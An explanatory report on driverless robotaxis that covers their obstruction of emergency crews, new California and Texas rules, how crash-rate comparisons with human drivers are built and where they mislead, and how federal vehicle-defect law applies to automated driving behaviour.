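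A case in Dallas shows how long a takeover can take. On May 28, 2026, a gas explosion destroyed part of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff district and killed three people. (Some reports date the incident to June, when video of it came out.) Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable, found an empty Waymo car sideways across a street near the fire. He told it to go forward and reached in for the steering wheel before the car connected him to a remote assistant. After more than 30 seconds, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant wanted his agency and badge number first. The exchange took about three and a half minutes, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

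Waymo disputes part of this. It told KERA News that the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other drivers were, and that the street "remained clear" while Banda dealt with the car. But Audacy's *Dallas deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks* reports that he was clearing a path for fire engines. Both accounts could be partly true, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. There is no evidence that the car contributed to the deaths, and a fire crew had reached the building before it exploded.

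The identity check makes the car harder to steal, but responders must prove who they are while the emergency continues. The method also requires a steering wheel, which the Zoox shuttle and Tesla Cybercab lack, so those companies will have to offer crews another way to move a stuck vehicle.

### Counting incidents and measuring harm

These cases became public in several ways. A bystander filmed the Austin ambulance, a Dallas television station obtained the bodycam video, and the San Francisco figures came from city officials and a public hearing. Journalists have found other cases, and CNN also investigated disruptions to emergency responses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises CNN's finding that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new problems for cities.

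None of these reporting routes produces a full count. If a car blocks a fire engine for 90 seconds on a quiet street, the incident goes unrecorded unless someone films it or a crew member reports it. Austin's public dashboard listed 248 incidents involving driverless cars by late April 2026, including collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police directions. The city does not verify the reports, so some may be wrong, and many incidents are presumably never reported to it.

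Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many emergency scenes the cars handled properly. Waymo's cars encounter active emergency vehicles about 50,000 times a week in California, according to a company statement that Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* reports secondhand. Even at September's ridership, that would be one encounter for every seven rides. The figure must therefore include many ambulances that simply drove past, so it is not a count of difficult scenes. If it is roughly right, it suggests that the cars deal with most emergency vehicles without trouble.

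There is also little evidence about whether these delays have harmed patients. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without resuscitation or a defibrillator. At that rate, the 40-minute delay in San Francisco could have killed a critically ill patient, and even the two-minute delay in Austin could have mattered. But none of the published accounts links a death or a worse injury to a blocked crew. Establishing such a link would require the patient's medical record and a good estimate of when the ambulance would otherwise have arrived. Paige Ellis, an Austin council member, plausibly predicted at the April hearing that a blockage would eventually prove deadly.

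There seems to be no comparable rate of obstruction for human drivers, who also freeze, fail to hear sirens and park in front of hydrants. Crews rarely have a reason to record squeezing past a confused motorist. Robotaxis might obstruct crews less often than people do. A fair comparison would measure minutes of obstruction per encounter for both, which nobody appears to have done.

Even if the rates were equal, two differences would matter. A firefighter can usually get a confused driver to move by banging on the window, but that doesn't work on an empty car. Driverless cars in a fleet can also fail all over a city in one evening because they run the same software and rely on the same remote staff, whereas human drivers make their mistakes independently.

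### Training responders

Waymo's oldest remedy is to teach crews how to deal with its cars. The company says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, up from about 25,000 at the time of the San Francisco outage. It also publishes response guides for its vehicles and offers a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). Training clearly helped in Austin, where the officer knew how to move the car. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas safe-transport campaign group, noted that no such system existed four years earlier.

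Training helps responders handle driverless cars, but many of them think that isn't their job. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained at the March hearing that her city's crews had become a roadside assistance service. Futurism reported that during the outage, police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. After the July letter, Axios wrote that the industry could address the problem with better technology or with more remote staff who can get cars out of the way quickly.

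Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required companies to get state authorisation to carry passengers without a driver. A company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law and provide a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with them. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the rules as a response to blocked crews, although legislators had ordered them in 2025, before the Austin shooting. A 2017 state law bars Texas cities from adding their own rules.

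### California's rules on emergencies and traffic violations

California goes further with AB 1777, a 2024 law that set out new duties toward emergency crews. Legislators passed it after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026, and has phased them in since.

From July 1, 2026, a company must staff an emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what is happening around the car, so a call centre that only takes messages does not qualify. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that connects responders to remote staff within 30 seconds. Remote assistants must follow first responders' instructions and be able to immobilise the car. If the car has a manual override, they must help crews use it. A 53-minute hold in December 2025 would clearly have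 violated these rules had they been in force. However, the rules do not limit how long it takes to move the car, and in Dallas most of the delay came after the assistant had answered.

Emergency officials can also declare a no-go zone, which the rules call an avoidance area, by sending the company an electronic message. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area and keep out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must keep the instruction in force for as long as the official specifies, according to the DMV's reasons for the rules. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car already stuck inside the zone may be unable to obey it.

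No-go zones could prevent more trouble than any of the other measures, because a car that never reaches a scene does not have to interpret it. Their effect depends heavily on how large they are and how quickly they are set up. Austin officials expected companies to close off a radius of about 1,000 feet around a major emergency, but on the night of the shooting the zone was much smaller and took too long to set up. The companies had no legal duty to meet that expectation, a gap that California's rule fills.

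California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket. The process took effect on July 1, 2026, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the police news site Officer.com. The Assembly committee's paper gives January 1, but the DMV did not adopt the regulations until April, so July is more likely.

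The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving put others in clear danger. The DMV can then request video and driving data. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to hand over a complaint against itself.

The notice carries no set penalty either. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that "just keeping score" might be enough to change its behaviour. He said that what happens afterwards is what counts. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or territory without revoking its permit, powers it lacked with Cruise in 2023. The Assembly committee found it unclear when, if ever, notices would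 lead to such restrictions.

The regulations should eventually improve the data too. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an active scene. But the definition covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely. Most of the 1,593 stops during the outage would probably not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The cars lined up in front of Austin's ambulances would not have counted either, if they drove themselves away after remote staff intervened.

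Some of these rules may face a legal challenge. The blog Inside Global Tech argues that requiring a two-way voice device may amount to regulating vehicle design, which is NHTSA's role. The phone line and no-go zones seem less open to challenge because they govern how a company operates its fleet.

On July 16, San Francisco Mayor Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary for additional standards covering driverless cars during major events and emergencies. His letter cited dozens of Waymo cars that got stuck in traffic lanes and blocked shuttle buses on July 4, according to Witherite Law Group, a plaintiffs' law firm critical of the company. The 30-second phone rule had taken effect three days before those cars stopped.

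## What crash rates measure and what they leave out

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything leaves its operator's crash rate unchanged. That rate is usually stated per million miles:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven × 1,000,000

To compare a fleet with human drivers, researchers calculate how much lower its rate is:

relative reduction = 1 − (fleet's crash rate ÷ human crash rate)

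*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, and is a useful outside check on Waymo's own analysis, which shows 82% fewer injury crashes. Both percentages depend on what counts as a crash and which human driving Waymo is compared with.

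### Choosing a human benchmark

Researchers call the human crash rate in such a comparison the benchmark. It should cover the same kind of driving as the fleet's rate. A national average is a poor choice because crash rates vary a lot between cities and are generally higher in the dense parts of a city. Both analyses leave freeways out of the human figures because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study period.

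A comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates must also count crashes of the same severity. Robotaxi companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report, whereas the human figures come from police records. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. Waymo corrects its human injury benchmark for this. If police recorded 68 injury crashes, Waymo would assume that 100 took place, which raises the human rate by nearly half.

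A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human figure must count vehicles too. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower rate would make the fleet look nearly 80% worse than it should.

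Even a well-matched benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects average human driving, which is a lower standard than what a sober, attentive person can achieve. Waymo says it would be hard to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or it was not really a crash, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

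The researchers then read the written account of each of the 736 remaining crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted any crash that set off an airbag and excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where fewer than two agreed.

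The researchers judged that 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, were or might be serious enough to report. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including the 64 with no human driver in the car. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' |
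| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate there at about half the human rate. Across all four cities, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the overall difference.

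Results for some kinds of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but three crashes are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

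The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to judge severity from short, company-written accounts, nearly all of them partly redacted. Their judgments seem reasonable, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and only 16% of the others. The researchers also grouped the "maybe" cases with the definite ones, which counts against Waymo.

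The figures for human drivers covered a wider area than Waymo's service. In the San Francisco region, they included Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because they had no mileage figures by speed limit.

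Teoh and colleagues warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service safe, and that their results may not hold for other companies or for cities Waymo enters later. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Eric Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that there are many ways to measure safety and that crash rates are "a really important one".

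### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It adds Atlanta to the four cities above. Waymo counts every crash in which someone alleged an injury, without guessing which ones a person would have reported, and compares that number with the corrected police figures.

By this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction in the number of injury crashes was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15, compared with an expected 404. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

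Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. This would make sense if most of them involve other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind, as in the IIHS study, because a robotaxi has limited ways to prevent that.

Waymo analyzed its own product, but outsiders can check much of the analysis. The crash reports are public, the company publishes its mileage by area, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The mileage is harder to verify, and the IIHS study also relied on it. Another limit, raised by analysts and reported by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

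### Why the percentages differ

The 68% and 82% figures differ mostly because they cover different kinds of crashes. The institute's 68% includes crashes that only damaged property. When Teoh and colleagues looked at injury crashes alone, they found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The rates behind those two percentages are very different, however, as the injury crashes per million miles show:

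| Area | IIHS: Waymo cars | IIHS: human drivers | IIHS: reduction | Waymo: Waymo cars | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 78% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's figure for its own cars is more than double the institute's, probably because it includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues judged nobody would have reported. Waymo's human benchmark is also about two and a half times as high as the institute's. The two differences roughly cancel out, so 81% and 82% agree closely partly by luck.

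In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's human benchmark is higher than the institute's, and the correction for unreported crashes could account for about all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high, and the correction can explain only a small part of that. Most of the rest is presumably due to geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while the institute averaged over the whole region.

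Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a car that drives all day in central San Francisco should not be held to the crash rate of a quiet suburb. For that reason, the institute's 35% figure for the city probably understates Waymo's advantage. But Waymo's result depends more on the company's own modelling choices. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. That is still a large difference, and Waymo's advantage remains under any plausible benchmark in either study.

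Injury figures also make robotaxis look slightly better at driving than they are, because an empty car has nobody in it to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of those crashes, 81% only damaged property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo car had someone inside. Having fewer people at risk does benefit the public, though Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add to total traffic.

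### Deaths and other rare events

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful figures. The institute studied 50 million Waymo miles and found no deaths. On the same streets, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash on average, with a one in three chance of none, so Waymo's record is encouraging but weak evidence of safety.

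Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* miles, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. The rule works because, for an event with rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After 50 million miles without the event, the upper limit is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human figure.

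The national death rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles (3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. With one death, it would need about 430 million miles. Companies also change their software many times over that distance, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

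Waymo partly avoids this problem by grouping deaths with serious injuries, which are more common. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark predicts, about 3 instead of 58. That gap is hard to attribute to chance and suggests that the cars also avoid many deaths, though it does not measure the death rate directly.

### Tesla's disputed statistics

Tesla's best-known safety claims are about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance feature in its customers' cars, not about its robotaxis. According to a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using the feature "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In the letter, Markey and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Morrison that these claims were misleading, relying largely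 on a Reuters investigation.

Their most serious objection is that Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with a human benchmark of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder crashes. Such a mismatch would also distort Waymo's results. Waymo's cars have 0.29 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag, 82% fewer than the matching human benchmark of 1.61. Compared with the human benchmark for all injury crashes, the same rate would look like a 92% reduction.

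The senators also objected that Tesla counts a crash only if the feature was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, because a driver may take over from a system that is making a mistake and still crash moments later. Tesla's automatic reporting can also miss a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go uncounted.

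They also criticize Tesla for comparing its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. The same criticism applies to Waymo, whose main analysis uses the general human-driven fleet as its benchmark, although the company has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a separate comparison with newer cars.

The published figures cannot establish that Tesla's feature is ten times safer than ordinary driving, though their flaws don't show that it is more dangerous. Even if the method were sound, the figures would be poor evidence about Tesla's robotaxis, because a supervised car has a person who can prevent a crash. To judge the robotaxis' safety, outsiders would need a clear count of driverless miles, which Tesla's announcement of 10 million "autonomous" miles did not provide.

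### What the Standing General Order covers

The robotaxi crash counts in both the IIHS and Waymo analyses come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It gives companies two deadlines for reporting crashes on public roads:

- **Within five days** of learning of it, they must report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit.
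- **By the 15th of the following month**, they must report any other crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Below $1,000, they must report it only if the robotaxi hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved.

Earlier versions had no damage threshold, so companies reported almost any contact. The 2025 change mainly removed minor crashes in which another driver bumped into a robotaxi. NHTSA also dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. The new threshold is closer to those states set for police reports, which makes comparisons with human drivers easier. Because fewer crashes now qualify, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

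Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the revision did little about crashes that companies fail to report. It raised the problem again when NHTSA sought to renew the order in 2026, noting that a company has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it (Consumer Reports, 2026). Ford, for example, learned of one fatal crash involving its driver assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. This is probably a smaller problem for robotaxis, whose operators monitor them constantly.

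Carmakers wanted lighter rules, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to stop requiring reports of damage below $1,000 and to shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in European rules. NHTSA turned down both sides. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of reporting and kept the 2025 thresholds. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

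The order still does not require companies to report their mileage. IIHS, the two senators and the carmakers' group have all pointed out, for different reasons, that crash counts mean little without it. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but without a reporting requirement, the public has to rely on whatever mileage companies choose to publish.

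### Blocked ambulances and the reporting rules

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so a company does not have to report an incident in which its robotaxi only delays an ambulance. Waymo would have had to report the incident in Austin, where one of its cars backed over a fire hose, only if someone alleged that the car had damaged the hose or something else.

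One important exception is that the definition includes a car that contributes to somebody else's collision. If an ambulance swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a parked car, the robotaxi's operator might have to report it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave that crash out, because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. The company has a sound statistical reason for this, since police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, but a crash caused by a blockage could therefore be missing from the published rate.

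The senators asked Morrison in June to require reports of interference with emergency vehicles, sudden stops and traffic violations. NHTSA had decided against a similar expansion of reporting a few weeks earlier, saying that reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies. However, the order states that NHTSA may investigate incidents that are not crashes.

### How a failure at emergency scenes can disappear in the average

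A crash rate can reveal little about emergency scenes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and has 120 crashes in ordinary traffic, or 1.20 per million miles. If human drivers in the same places have 4.00 per million, the fleet's rate is 70% lower.

Suppose also that the fleet encounters an active emergency scene once every 10,000 miles, or 10,000 times a year. If it blocks or delays the crew at 1% of those scenes, and one in 50 of those failures ends in a crash, it would obstruct 100 crews and have two extra crashes a year. The last column shows the results if it failed ten times as often.

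| | No failures | Fails at 1% of scenes | Fails at 10% of scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crews obstructed | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total crashes | 120 | 122 | 140 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 70% | 69.5% | 65% |

Two extra crashes would be impossible to notice, because the yearly count for a fleet that averages 120 crashes typically varies by about 11 through chance. Even the fleet that obstructed 1,000 crews would still be far safer than human drivers when measured by crashes.

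Real fleets may do much better or worse than this, because nobody has published the failure rate. The result also depends on the assumption that few blockages end in a crash, which fits the known cases in San Francisco, Austin and Dallas.

### The Santa Monica collision

Crash counts can also mislead in the other direction, because they include collisions without showing whether the car drove badly. At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She was crossing mid-block, and the car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

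The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit her. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that she had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. It also reported that a remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

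Waymo argues that the car did well because, according to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver might have hit the girl at more than twice the speed (The Auto Wire, *NHTSA Investigates Waymo After Autonomous Vehicle Hits Child*). If the model is right, the car's fast reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

But the comparison seems to start at the moment she appeared, with the human driver already travelling at the same speed as the Waymo car. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, because it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who knows how children behave outside a school might have expected one to run out from behind a parked car.

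NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is examining this second question. On January 28, it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001), the first formal stage of a defect investigation, into an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. In the *ODI Resume* (2026), which sets out the scope, the office asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school and how many children were nearby. The office also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones at busy times, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what Waymo did after the collision.

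Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

In Waymo's analysis, the collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes. It would count the same whether the car had prevented serious harm to the girl or had been driving too fast for the street. If she had run out a few seconds later, after the car had passed, the car would have approached the school in the same way, but there would have been no crash to report and probably no investigation.

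## When driving behaviour counts as a safety defect

A vehicle can have a safety defect under federal law before it has injured anyone. Courts settled this in the 1970s, in cases about broken wheels, steering parts and engine fires, and NHTSA applies the same rule to software. No court appears to have decided whether an automated system's driving can be a defect, because companies have recalled their robotaxis without contesting the issue in court. NHTSA's position is fairly secure where the driving could cause a collision. It is much weaker where a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance and the delay harms a patient elsewhere.

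### What the statute covers

The recall power comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 30102 defines "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. It defines "motor vehicle safety" as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against "unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident". Failing brakes create the first kind of risk, and an airbag that doesn't inflate creates the second.

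NHTSA can treat driving behaviour as a safety defect because the legal definition of a defect includes "performance". The Senate's 1966 bill left that word out of the definition. The House added it, but neither the House report nor the final conference report explained its scope. How a robotaxi drives is its performance in any ordinary sense of the word, even though nobody in Congress had self-driving cars in mind.

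Under sections 30118 to 30120, a manufacturer's recall duty begins when it decides in good faith that a defect relates to safety, or when NHTSA decides so after hearing the manufacturer's side. The manufacturer then chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation.

A manufacturer that refuses to carry out a recall can make the government prove in federal court that a defect exists and that it poses an unreasonable risk. The court hears the evidence afresh.

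### The General Motors cases

Most of the law on those two questions comes from lawsuits between the government and General Motors (GM) in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The earliest, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned an optional three-piece wheel on about 200,000 pickup trucks from the early 1960s. Some of the wheels broke suddenly on the road. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies, and argued that only failures in trucks used within the owner's manual limits should count. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause.

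The judges rejected both positions. They held that a component is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The government does not have to identify an engineering cause. A manufacturer can still avoid a defect finding by proving that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen, and the court sent the case back so that GM could try to prove this.

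A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and judges consider how often comparable parts fail and how much safety depends on the part. In the GM case, the government had sworn statements about 436 broken wheels, roughly one in every 1,900 that GM had fitted, and a statistician's projection of 1,503. The court thought this was clearly sufficient. If robotaxis mishandled one in every 1,900 encounters with emergency vehicles, the 50,000 encounters that Waymo reportedly has in California each week would produce about 26 failures. A court might not count encounters the way it counts wheels, but a small failure rate would not by itself rule out a defect.

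The ruling also makes it harder for a developer to excuse a failure by calling the situation unusual. The judges wrote that Congress was concerned with "the myriad conditions of use experienced by the public", not with proving-ground results. Morrison similarly wrote that emergency scenes are not edge cases.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. When the arm broke, the driver lost control of the steering. GM had sold about six times as many replacements for these cars as for neighbouring model years, and it conceded that the part was defective. But it disputed the danger, which nobody had done in the wheels case, arguing that the arms broke only during parking and slow turns. The cars had covered about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from the fault. GM's expert predicted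 two injuries, and less than a 1% chance of a death, over the cars' remaining lifetime.

GM won at trial, but the appeals court held that the government should have won without one. In a single paragraph, the majority reasoned that steering arms had failed in cars on the road and that a failure took away the driver's control. Judge Harold Leventhal dissented in part because he would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless. But he also wrote that, early in a model's life, the government could act without waiting "to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

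Later in 1977, the D.C. Circuit went a little further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, a case about a plug that could fall out of a carburettor and let petrol spill onto the engine. GM knew of at least 665 fires but no more than 15 injuries, and predicted at most three more. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonable from something so plainly dangerous, and that the Act's purpose was to prevent serious injuries before they happened.

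These decisions are strong authority for acting early, but they are less useful for software because they involved GM wheels, steering arms and carburettors that had physically failed many times.

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the government, which had no broken part to show. NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a line of compact models, locked too early under braking, making the cars spin. It had thousands of complaints but no engineering explanation. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 other cars, and the X-cars braked as well as their rivals or better. The judges reasoned that cars skid for many reasons, including the driver's braking and the state of the road, so NHTSA had to show that the vehicle was responsible. They noted that NHTSA had once settled with Ford, without a recall, over 23,000 reports of cars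 slipping from park into reverse, partly because nobody could separate the driver's role from the car's. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that NHTSA closed three investigations because they resembled a case it had lost on appeal, probably this one.

The X-car decision would help a robotaxi developer much less than it helped GM. The software is the driver, so a driving error is the vehicle's own performance, and the car's cameras and logs record what happened. The developer could still try GM's other tactic and show that its cars handle the situation no worse than competing automated vehicles.

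### NHTSA's 2016 bulletin on software

NHTSA (2016) applied this case law to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin, *Safety-Related Defects and Automated Safety Technologies*, which expressly covers fully self-driving vehicles. The agency considers software, including updates released after the sale, to be motor vehicle equipment. A company that supplies only the automated driving system therefore has recall duties too.

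NHTSA's boldest step is to treat a software fault as a defect before it has caused any failure. In the wheels case, the judges let the government rely on a part's record of failures when it did not know the cause. NHTSA infers that it needs no such record when it does know the cause, and concludes that for software "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". On this view, if engineers find code that would make a car drive past a stopped school bus, the company must report a defect even if no car has yet done so. The inference is sensible, but it goes beyond the facts of the GM cases.

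NHTSA also gives one quotation more authority than it has. It cites the pitman arm case for the idea that a systematic defect in a class of vehicles is "prima facie an unreasonable risk", meaning that a court should presume the risk is unreasonable unless the manufacturer disproves it. Those words come from Leventhal's partial dissent, though NHTSA doesn't say so at that point in the bulletin. The error probably matters little, since the majority was harder on GM than he was.

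The bulletin still appears to be current guidance. NHTSA lists it on its *Guidance Documents* page, and the guidance that the agency began updating in July 2026 is a different document, from 2017. But the bulletin is not legally binding, as NHTSA acknowledged when issuing it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have also had no duty to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The bulletin is therefore a good guide to what NHTSA would argue in court, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether the agency would win.

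### School buses and closed lanes

Passing a stopped school bus is the easiest robotaxi behaviour to classify as a safety defect. Drivers have to stop because children may be crossing, and a robotaxi that carries on might hit one, which would be an accident caused by the vehicle's performance. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so a developer can foresee these stops. Every car with the same software presumably has the same fault. Under the reasoning of the carburettor case, the possible harm is severe enough that NHTSA would not need to predict many injuries.

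A developer might argue that its car had detected that no child was near and would have braked for one. GM similarly argued that its steering arms broke only when it was safe, and the majority decided that the argument did not warrant a trial. The argument might be stronger for a car that can see the road, but Waymo did not test it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars over how they drove around school buses, although they had injured nobody.

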